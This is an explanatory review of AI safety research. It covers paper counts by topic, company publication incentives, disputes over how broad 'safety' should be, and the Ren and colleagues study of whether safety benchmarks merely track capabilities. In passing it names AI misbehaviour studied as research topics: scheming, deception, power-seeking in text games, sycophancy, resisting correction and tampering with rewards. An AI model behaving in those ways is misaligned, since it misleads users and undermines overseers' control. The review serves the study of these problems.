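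By this count, there were 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences almost tripled in size over the same six years, but safety's share of papers also rose, from 0.5% to 6.4%. If the share had stayed at 0.5%, there would have been only about 100 safety papers in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout, and safety overtook them in 2025.

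To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from another developer classify samples of the papers. The two models agreed on which papers to keep 98% of the time at the first stage and 85% at the second. Most papers passed the second stage, however, so the models would often have agreed there by chance. One author then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96.

These checks could not catch papers that both models got wrong, and a second human judge might have decided differently. Still, labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a steep rise, and the count before the second stage follows the same curve.

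### How much of it concerns catastrophes

Three topics make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers: interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming, the search for ways to make a model misbehave (422); and alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour (398).

Silva and Oduro count only 28 papers, or 1.3%, as research on catastrophic risk. These cover scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developers. The same data also support much higher figures, though someone worried about dilution could quote this one as proof that the field has lost its way.

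| Topics that count as work on catastrophic risk | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| All of these, plus model organisms, agent foundations and scalable oversight | 181 | 8.3% |
| All of these, plus interpretability | 942 | 43% |

The figure of 28 is probably too low because it relies on each paper's main topic. A study of whether an attack can get a model to help make a nerve agent could count as red-teaming, and a method for training models not to deceive people could count as alignment training. A strict critic might still lower the figure, since 11 of the 28 papers are about tests for dangerous capabilities, which reveal a danger without reducing it.

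Few people would object to counting work on model organisms as safety research, but there are only three papers on them. Model organisms are models that researchers give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, in order to study it. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, has 37 papers. Its purpose fits the narrow sense of "AI safety" very well, but its prospects are doubtful. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of its main proponents, has moved away from it after growing pessimistic about getting results in time.

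Most of the increase to 181 comes from the 113 papers on scalable oversight, a term Ren and colleagues think people now apply too loosely. Without these papers, the total is 68, or 3.1%.

Interpretability makes the largest difference. Many people worried about catastrophes work on it because a reliable way to read a model's goals could expose a model that was deceiving its developers. But under Silva and Oduro's rules, any interpretability research that gives general insight into how models reason counts as safety, even if it studies only toy models. One paper they count as safety presents a way of interpreting diffusion models, which generate images, and applies it to bias.

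Adding red-teaming and alignment training to the table would bring the total to 1,762 papers, or 81%. Someone could even argue that all 2,182 papers qualify, since Silva and Oduro defined safety in terms of highly capable systems from the start.

Papers explicitly about catastrophes appear to be rare at these conferences. Most safety papers there develop general methods, and how much those methods help prevent catastrophes depends on how people use them.

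The mix of topics has also changed. Research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, testing and constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 18% to 0.6% because the field grew while the number of papers on the topic stayed about the same, at six in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

### What AI companies publish

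The conference count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It also leaves out the conferences' separate programmes for datasets and benchmarks, where a test for dangerous capabilities might well appear. Much of the work on catastrophic risk appears in these places or on web forums. METR, for example, published its assessment of Anthropic as a report on a website.

Delaney and colleagues searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as preprints, for research from January 2022 to July 2024. They kept 80 papers that could help developers build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each in the category that fitted it best. The last column of the table summarises some of the incentives they identified.

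| Topic | Papers | How it could help or hurt the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 (39%) | Makes assistants more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Impresses technical recruits and may help to meet rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Allows customers to use models where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Supports safety claims and helps to satisfy regulators |
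| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Could make autonomous systems less useful |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Makes models more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 (3%) | Helps with privacy law and avoids embarrassing leaks |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | Could alarm the public and increase legal liability |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Brings less credit, because blame for failures is hard to assign |
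| Control | 0 | Suggests that the company distrusts its own models |

Safety evaluations make up 11% of the papers in Delaney and colleagues' sample, while tests for dangerous capabilities make up 0.5% of Silva and Oduro's. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Delaney and colleagues selected papers for their relevance to large-scale risks and also counted tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm. But the gap is large enough to suggest that conference papers underrepresent this kind of work.

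Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for each topic: the company's reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes products more useful. All three favour work on human feedback. A model trained on people's preferences embarrasses its maker less often, is less likely to produce illegal material, and does more of what customers ask. The incentives discourage work on model organisms. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may frighten the public, give lawmakers a reason to regulate, and make it easier for a court to find that the company knew of the danger.

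The totals fit this account fairly well but don't prove it. Companies published only three papers on honest AI, even though it would be extremely valuable to them. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies may keep such findings to themselves because competitors could use them. If so, companies might research useful topics more but publish less about them, which makes paper counts a poor test of how much usefulness influences research. Anthropic pioneered model organisms despite the incentives against them, so the values of a company's staff may matter too.

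Small changes in method can also alter a count of 80 papers. An earlier version left out relevant papers because of an error in the team's code. Even the corrected version has no papers on interacting AI systems, although DeepMind had published some, such as a test of how well AI systems cooperate. Some did not qualify because their first author worked elsewhere or their title lacked the right keywords.

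Delaney and colleagues warned that research on model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design might progress slowly unless governments, charities or universities took it up. The conference data give little sign that anyone has done so on a large scale. Among papers from 2020 to 2025, Silva and Oduro found only three on model organisms and 19 on the safety of interacting systems.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as "safety and reliability" research, which they defined to include bias and problems that arise after a product's release.

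Strauss and colleagues also found that companies concentrate on alignment and testing, but they worried that too little research covers areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with these areas. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people concerned about existential risk. Delaney and colleagues had looked at much of the same corporate research, but they found too little on some of the ways advanced systems could go badly wrong.

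### The argument that "safety" is too narrow

Silva and Oduro argue that "safety" has become the dominant way to assess AI and that its meaning is too narrow because it excludes racial and social harms. This is almost the opposite of the worry that the term is being diluted. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers they examined mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

Silva and Oduro's explanation draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. On this view, people call a danger a catastrophe when it would reach that man and bias when it falls on Black people. Silva and Oduro conclude that the distinction does not depend on how severe the harm is.

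Part of the result comes from their method, because they told the models to classify most research on social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and offer evidence that depends less on the classification. Of the 254 papers they found that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

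Some of these papers found that filters for toxic language and hate speech can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Developers use such filters to make their systems safer, so the harm is a failure of a safety measure, but the papers presented it as a matter of ethics.

Silva and Oduro also report that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. This figure is less persuasive because their rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore be counted as mentioning no such harm.

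The data also can't show why work on racial harm appears under "ethics". Safety researchers may have ignored or rejected it, but researchers who study racism may also prefer to publish where reviewers know the subject.

The fear of dilution and the complaint about exclusion can both be justified. In these data, papers focused on race outnumber the 28 papers on catastrophic risk by nine to one, and they also outnumber the wider group of 181. Most safety papers belong to neither group and are about the behaviour and inner workings of models. Of these, 94% rely on automated measurements and only about 1% involve studies with people.

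*AI Safety for Everyone* describes published safety research as already broad. In November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two research databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed the citations of 11 influential papers. Of the 2,783 papers they found, they kept the 383 that gave a clear need for safe AI as their motivation and had lessons beyond a single application.

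They sorted these papers into eight categories of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples that make a classifier perform badly. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, adds that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

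Much of the difference from Silva and Oduro's account comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro would put a paper about mislabelled training examples in their reliability class, whereas a search for "robust" is bound to find many such papers. The review also left out web forums and most preprints, where people worried about extinction often publish, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The review therefore shows that many researchers who give safety as a reason for their work are trying to make ordinary systems reliable, but not what most people who use the phrase "AI safety" mean by it.

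Kasirzadeh thinks a broad definition would reduce "compliance theatre", because companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of making pledges about distant disasters. One objection is that today's remedies might not work on a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh replies that aviation also became safe gradually, as engineers learned from failures. This is a good answer for accidents that people survive and can investigate, but a weaker one for a permanent loss of control, after which nobody could apply the lesson. Kasirzadeh does want to keep such catastrophes on the agenda, and argues that visible short-term benefits could help sustain investment in preventing them.

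### How the definition changes the size of the field

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a wider definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, but lacked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest. They first searched these for 102 ethics keywords and 114 safety keywords, which ranged from "power-seeking" to "explainability" and "testing". In a trial, the safety keywords wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated papers as safety research, so Roytburg and Miller had a language model check whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic.

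They ended up with 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords and 609 that matched both. The safety total looks close to Silva and Oduro's 2,182, but the two sets contain largely different papers. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, leaving aside those on explainability, and compared them with the results of their own first stage:

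| Silva and Oduro's class | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Reliability | 31% |
| Safety | 27% |
| Ethics | 10% |

The two teams therefore agreed on only about a quarter of these papers. They agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, which suggests that researchers have a more settled idea of what AI ethics covers.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) used a looser definition in *Brainrot* and found still more papers. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safe", "harm", "risk", "fairness" and "factual". This gave more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 alone, about 12% of all papers at the conferences they covered, though they could not check the matches by hand. They still considered this field too narrow. They worry that people may lose skills or become addicted through relying on AI, but they found only ten papers on cognitive and mental health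 among about 18,000 published in 2025.

The definition affects the measured growth rate of safety research as well as its size. With Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords, safety rose from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025, an increase of a third. With Silva and Oduro's definition, it more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences, but a gap like this makes sense because fairness and factual accuracy were well-established topics before chatbots became popular. Research on highly capable models grew fastest, which suggests that broader topics haven't simply displaced the original one, although much of the new research may have little to do with catastrophes.

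Roytburg and Miller also studied coauthorship and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The connections between the two groups depended heavily on a few well-connected authors. Adopting a broad definition alone would not create a single field.

### What would show that the label has expanded

Silva and Oduro used the same definition for all six years, and Chalkidis and Søgaard used the same keywords throughout, so a change in what they were counting can't explain the growth they report. But a fixed definition is not enough to show that the category expanded, because both teams counted papers that fitted their own criteria, whether or not those papers were presented as AI safety work. Of the abstracts that Silva and Oduro classed as safety, 37% don't describe any harm.

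To find out whether the meaning of "AI safety" has widened, researchers would have to collect the papers that use the term each year and count how many fit a fixed, narrow definition. Suppose 40 papers used the term in 2020 and 30 of them fitted the narrow sense. If 1,000 papers used it in 2025 and 750 fitted, the field would have grown 25-fold without any widening of the term. If only 300 fitted, the term would have widened a great deal, even though the number of papers fitting the narrow sense would have grown tenfold. Silva and Oduro's method would show rapid growth in both cases.

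None of these studies makes that comparison, but Silva and Oduro plan to release their data, which would make it fairly easy. Someone could search the abstracts for "AI safety" and check whether a growing share of the matches falls in the reliability, ethics or general machine learning classes. Growth in the reliability class would be harder to interpret. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already included systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, so a rise in papers on that subject could be a return to its 2016 agenda.

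## Do safety benchmarks measure capabilities? The 2024 correlation study

Many safety papers support their claims with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. One benchmark might test whether a model repeats common myths, another whether it refuses to help with a crime. If scores on a safety benchmark go up whenever models become more capable, a developer can report progress on safety without having done any safety research.

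Ren and colleagues examined how many safety benchmarks have this weakness. They published their study as a preprint in July 2024 and as a conference paper that December. Nearly all the models they tested were publicly downloadable, and all dated from 2024 or earlier, so the results apply to an earlier generation of AI. The method works just as well on newer models, and people can use it to check one kind of safety-washing charge against data.

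### How the study scored capabilities

The preprint covers 26 chat models, which are trained to hold conversations, and 27 base models, which are trained only to predict text. Ren and colleagues analysed each group separately, in four steps.

1. They tested every model on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common sense). The results form a matrix, a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
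2. They normalised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. Without this step, a benchmark would count for more just because its scores were widely spread.
3. They combined the columns into a single capabilities score for each model, using the first principal component. This is the weighted mix of benchmarks that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models.
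4. They compared the models' order by capabilities score with their order on a safety benchmark. The result is that benchmark's capabilities correlation.

Here is the method applied to four invented models, three capability benchmarks and two safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Capabilities score | Truthfulness test | Flattery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 20% | −1.8 | 52% | 90% |
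| B | 50% | 50% | 10% | −1.3 | 55% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 70% | 30% | 1.3 | 61% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 60% | 40% | 1.8 | 60% | 60% |

Model D's knowledge score is 15 points above the average of 55%. Dividing 15 by the standard deviation of 11.2 points gives a normalised score of 1.34. The same calculation gives D 0.45 for reasoning and 1.34 for maths.

The weights depend on how well the benchmarks agree about the order of the models. Knowledge has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two, while reasoning and maths have a correlation of only 0.6 with each other. Knowledge therefore gets the largest weight, 0.61, and the others get 0.56 each. (In the language of linear algebra, the weights are the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix.) Model D's capabilities score is:

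0.61 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 0.45 + 0.56 × 1.34 = 1.8

The correlations are Spearman rank correlations, which use only the order of the models and ignore the size of the gaps between them. When there are no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The models rank in the same order on the truthfulness test as on capabilities, except that C and D swap places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, which is 0.8, or 80%. On the flattery test, where a higher score means less flattery, A does best and D does worst. The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is −80%. A developer who trained a more capable model could expect a better truthfulness score and a worse flattery score without working on either.

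For the real chat models, the first principal component accounted for about 71% of the variation on the capability benchmarks. Among base models, the capabilities score had a correlation of about 96% with the amount of computation used in training. If results on a benchmark rise with the capabilities score, a developer can therefore usually improve them by paying for a bigger training run.

### What counts as a high correlation

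Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, which is one reference point for judging whether a correlation is high. A fairer comparison for a safety benchmark is each capability benchmark's correlation with the combined score. Among chat models, these correlations ranged from 61.5% for a set of competition maths problems to 89.7% for medical exam questions, and averaged 83%. A safety benchmark with an 80% correlation therefore follows general capabilities about as closely as a typical capability benchmark does.

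The preprint treats correlations below 40% as low, which is sensible for a sample of this size. Even if a benchmark had nothing to do with capabilities, 26 unrelated models would produce a correlation between about −39% and 39% in 19 cases out of 20. But eight of these models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, so the true margin of error is probably wider. The choice of models can also change the result a great deal. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), one correlation fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

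### Which benchmarks followed capabilities

About half of the safety benchmarks in the preprint had high correlations with capabilities. The table gives a selection for chat models. A positive number means more capable models got safer scores.

| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Judging moral situations correctly | 82.2% |
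| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a popular misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers over several turns of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
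| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text games without behaving unethically | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The preprint calls benchmarks with high correlations "liable" to safetywashing, but a high correlation alone does not show that anyone has misled the public.

Scores on WMDP, the weapons benchmark, correlate with capabilities about as strongly as ETHICS scores do, but negatively, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. Ren and colleagues do not consider WMDP prone to safetywashing, since making a model more capable would lower its score. A gain on one safety benchmark is also little evidence about overall danger, because a larger model could be both better at spotting myths and more useful to someone building a weapon.

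ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise right and wrong, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves when bad behaviour is rewarded. A capable model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. The preprint suggests this distinction between knowledge and behaviour but warns against relying on it without measurements. *PropensityBench* (2025) later found a similar gap between capabilities and behaviour in newer models.

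Research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to cope with inputs designed to make it fail, supports the warning. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with general ability, while jailbreak tests had negative correlations. Both measure resistance to attack, but inferring from this that they are separate from general ability would be wrong for ANLI. AdvGLUE adds typos, misleading sentences and similar tricks to ordinary language questions. Its correlation was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the attacks barely changed what the test measured.

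How researchers score a benchmark can matter as much as its questions. TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capabilities comes from a multiple-choice version. When chat models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% if the answers only had to be true, and 72.9% if they also had to be informative. A model that replies "I have no comment" says nothing false, so a weak model can score well when answers only have to be true. Anyone who claims that truthfulness improves automatically with scale therefore needs to specify the measure.

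The conference paper adds a breakdown by type of capability. TruthfulQA had a correlation of 86% with general knowledge but 61% with mathematics, while biological weapons knowledge had correlations of −95% and −69% respectively. Tests of facts unsurprisingly correlate most strongly with other tests of facts, but the results still support the suspicion that TruthfulQA partly measures how much a model knows.

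The jangle fallacy is psychologists' term for assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. Ren and colleagues think some safety benchmarks lead people to make this mistake. If so, those benchmarks lack construct validity, which means they do not measure what their names suggest. A correlation alone cannot prove this, because two different properties can rise together.

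### How calibration can hide accuracy

How a calibration benchmark is scored can determine whether it measures capabilities. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 will be correct. Calibration matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust a model.

A common measure is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared gap between that number and the model's confidence. Lower scores are better. For a model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, the score is:

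0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

For a model that is right 90% of the time and says so, it is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from accuracy. A third model, right 90% of the time but always completely certain, makes the problem worse:

| Model | Right | Says it is sure | Calibration error | Brier score |
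|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest and honest | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.24 |
| Accurate and honest | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 0.09 |
| Accurate and overconfident | 90% | 100% | 10 points | 0.10 |

The overconfident model gets a far better Brier score than the modest one, although it never admits doubt. When a model always states the same confidence, the score splits neatly in two:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

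Only the first part concerns calibration, and root mean square (RMS) calibration error measures that part alone. It is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels.

The preprint's measurements agree with the algebra. Across chat models answering MMLU questions, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while performance on RMS calibration error had one of 20.1%. For models that classify images, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. (These are correlations with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capabilities score.)

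The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same. It becomes misleading as a measure of calibration when someone uses it to compare different models, as a marketing department might, because differences in accuracy also affect the score.

### Differential safety progress

Before Dan Hendrycks co-wrote the correlation study, he and Mazeika explained in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) why a better safety score may not be enough. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) They argue that intelligence can help or harm safety, and that a knowledgeable, quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind. A more capable model may avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal.

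Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher trying to improve on model A. Model B does better on a safety measure and has the same general capabilities. Model C does better on both. B is the clearer improvement, because C's extra capabilities may bring dangers that the safety measure misses. They call these side effects "capabilities externalities".

To show differential safety progress, a researcher has to measure a technique's effect on safety and its effect on general capabilities. The comparison is roughly:

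differential progress = safety gain − gain expected from the change in capabilities

One example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. Suppose ordinary image classifiers gain half a point in anomaly detection for every extra point of accuracy. A technique that adds four points of accuracy and two of anomaly detection has made no differential progress, because any equally accurate model would have detected as much. If it instead added three points of detection and none of accuracy, all three would be differential progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted real image classifiers this way and found that some methods improved detection with little effect on accuracy.

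Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the claim that safety researchers must advance capabilities themselves. One argument for it is that some long-term dangers appear only in more capable systems. They reply that plenty of other researchers are already advancing capabilities, and safety researchers can study the results. Another argument is that a well-meaning company should race ahead of less careful ones. They doubt that any company could reliably keep a large lead, and add that the money spent on racing might do more good in safety research.

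Differential progress describes a technique, while capabilities correlation describes a benchmark, so a technique could make differential progress even on TruthfulQA if it made a model less likely to repeat myths without teaching it anything else. The preprint accepts this but argues that researchers are unlikely to keep accounting for general capabilities properly. Early research on how image classifiers cope with blur and noise, for instance, used measures that adjusted for a model's general accuracy, but later research drifted towards measures that did not. When a benchmark becomes popular, people want higher scores, and using a more capable model is often the easiest way to get them.

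### What the researchers recommend

The preprint therefore advises researchers to publish a capabilities correlation with every new safety benchmark, and to design benchmarks with low correlations. For example, a truthfulness test that mixes accuracy, honesty and calibration could be narrowed to test only honesty. The preprint also advises developers to claim a safety improvement only if they have made differential progress.

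The case for low correlations is mainly about where safety researchers should direct their effort. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) base it on an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that methods that can use growing amounts of computing power tend to overtake the rest. If larger models will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers can leave it to the people building them and work on the problems that will remain. They think this focus could become urgent if AI begins to automate AI research, because safety research might then get little computing power.

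The advice on techniques is almost the reverse. An ideal safety technique would raise a benchmark's capabilities correlation, so that future models became safer as they became more capable. In the conference paper's example, a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation among base models was −0.25, so more capable models were somewhat more likely to help. Among chat models it was 0.55, so more capable models tended to refuse more.

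Researchers would thus look for a safety problem that scale does not solve, find a training method that makes models improve on it as they scale, and then move on. A high correlation can be a sign of past success or of a problem with the benchmark. The correlation alone is not enough to tell which, and a developer accused of safety-washing could fairly point to the research that made safety rise with capabilities.

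### Objections and replies

A commenter on the forum post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. The two could rise together without either causing the other, as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both grow with age. The commenter added that someone could artificially lower a benchmark's correlation by picking more models that had been through safety training.

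adamk, a co-author of the study, agreed that a correlation does not establish a cause and that it depends on the models and benchmarks chosen. adamk defended it as a practical starting point for predicting which problems will persist, and thought the method made most sense when all the models had received similar training.

The base models provide a partial check, because they have not had the later training that makes chat models safer:

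| Benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| ETHICS | 70.3% | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |

Safety training cannot be the main reason for the high correlations on GPQA, ETHICS and TruthfulQA, since those were already high without it. The objection is much stronger for refusing harmful requests, where the result changes a lot between base and chat models and could change again with a new training method.

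A property can also improve with scale and still matter. A more truthful chatbot in two years does not help a hospital that is using one this year. The conference paper partly accepts this, since it recommends continuing to measure such properties and notes that scale may improve some of them without ever fully solving the problem. The advice from adamk and colleagues also applies only to "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers compete for higher scores, and not to diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability.

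This reply works as long as the question is how to divide research effort and the trend continues, but trends can change. TruthfulQA scores tracked capabilities less closely among weaker models than among stronger ones, and adamk and colleagues think the same could happen with sycophancy. A researcher who chose to work on sycophancy because scale made it worse might later find that scale makes it better. It would be more dangerous if people neglected a problem because they expected larger models to solve it, and the improvement then stopped.

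A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would usually have a capabilities correlation close to zero. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation may reflect a flawed dataset, or one too small to detect modest progress. One way to check for noise is to see whether tests of similar properties agree. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the study's data for nine low-correlation benchmarks and found that many of them barely agreed with one another, although the three jailbreak tests did agree. The jailbreak tests are therefore probably measuring something real. The others may measure separate properties or just be noisy, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) leaves a similar question open for a larger set of benchmarks.

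Finally, a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. Suppose four models, from least to most capable, score 90.1%, 90.2%, 90.3% and 90.4% on a safety test. The correlation is 100%, but a company would gain little by advertising a 0.3-point improvement. Another commenter who raised this objection suggested also reporting how much scores vary between models, or using the slope, which is the rise in the safety score for a given rise in capabilities.

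adamk largely conceded the point, explaining that the team had concentrated on correlations in order to have one standard measure for every benchmark. If scores hardly change as models become more capable, a real safety technique should stand out, and the benchmark is harder to abuse. But adamk added that scores can also bunch together for reasons that have nothing to do with a benchmark's quality. A developer's claim is easiest to judge with both numbers, since the correlation shows whether capabilities could explain a gain and the slope shows how much of it they could explain.

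### How the two versions differ

Ren and colleagues presented the study at the NeurIPS conference on December 12, 2024. The conference version supports the preprint's best-known results, with correlations of 80% for ETHICS, 83% for TruthfulQA, −73% for sycophancy and about −87% for weapons knowledge. Other claims differ between the two versions, some of them sharply.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
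|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 26 | 22 |
| Capability benchmarks | 12 | 14 |
| GPQA | A safety benchmark that follows capabilities | One of the capability benchmarks |
| MACHIAVELLI | −46% to −53% | 46% to 55% |
| Ambiguous questions in BBQ, a bias test | −37% | 29% |
| Brier score | Improves strongly with accuracy | Gets slightly worse with capabilities |
| Main advice | Report correlations, design benchmarks with low ones, avoid unsupported safety claims | Work on benchmarks with low correlations, develop techniques that raise them |

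The preprint and the conference version also differ in tone. The preprint is largely about safetywashing and how it happens. The conference abstract by Ren and colleagues doesn't use the word, though the title still does, and focuses on choosing safety problems that scale will not solve. Someone who read only the conference version might be surprised to hear the study cited as an accusation against AI companies.

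The conference version came out after the preprint, but some of its text may be older. In reply to a comment on the forum post, adamk wrote that an earlier draft had put more emphasis on differences between classes of models, such as base and chat models, and the conference version has that emphasis. The differences between the two versions therefore do not reliably show which way the researchers changed their minds.

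Moving GPQA into the capabilities score makes sense if it mainly tests science knowledge, as the preprint argues. The move also means GPQA can no longer be examined as a safety benchmark, because a benchmark will correlate with a score that includes it. The change in BBQ matters less than it appears to, since both correlations are below the 40% threshold in absolute value.

The way the Brier score is calculated supports the preprint. A more accurate model gets a better score unless its calibration is much worse, and the conference version reports no relationship between capabilities and calibration error.

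The disagreement over MACHIAVELLI is more serious. The preprint reports that more capable chat models sought more power and committed more ethical violations in the games, while the conference version reports that they behaved better. The correlations are almost the same size with opposite signs, so one version may have reversed the scale by mistake, but neither version explains the change. The preprint also notes that scores on this benchmark varied little between models, so even a correlation with the correct sign would reveal little about how fast power-seeking rises or falls with capability. Until someone reruns the test with the study's public code, neither result is good evidence about whether more capable models seek more power.

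## What later studies found that safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues asked whether scores on safety benchmarks follow general capabilities. Later researchers have also asked whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. If two bias tests rank the same models in different orders, the claim "less biased" depends on which test the company ran, even if neither test is related to capabilities. Disagreement between tests that share a label is a more direct sign that the label covers too much than a correlation with capabilities is.

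### Convergence and discrimination

Psychologists check a new shyness test by comparing its results with those of other tests. The results should agree with those of other shyness tests, and much less with those of, say, a vocabulary test. In September 2026, Meera Desai and colleagues adapted these checks to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They call it convergence when tests of one concept agree, and discrimination when tests of different concepts agree less.

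If two bias tests correlate at 0.8 with each other but only 0.2 with a reasoning test, the word "bias" describes something the two tests share. If the figures were reversed, a model's score on one bias test would predict its score on the reasoning test better than its score on the other bias test.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They sorted the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, refusal and bias, according to what each benchmark's creators meant to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models used the right answer format. They then calculated the correlation between the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

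### Same label, different rankings

Safety tests with the same label often disagreed, whereas capability tests with the same label usually agreed. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for the safety tests. Results varied widely for refusal (declining harmful requests), safety detection (recognising harmful text) and bias, and many pairs of tests within these groups had correlations near or below zero.

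A second check used individual answers instead of rankings. Desai and colleagues tried to predict which questions a model would get right, first assuming that two benchmarks measure the same trait and then that each measures a separate one. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, assuming separate traits improved the predictions by 0.012 for capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for safety tests. The difference is small but consistent with the result from rankings.

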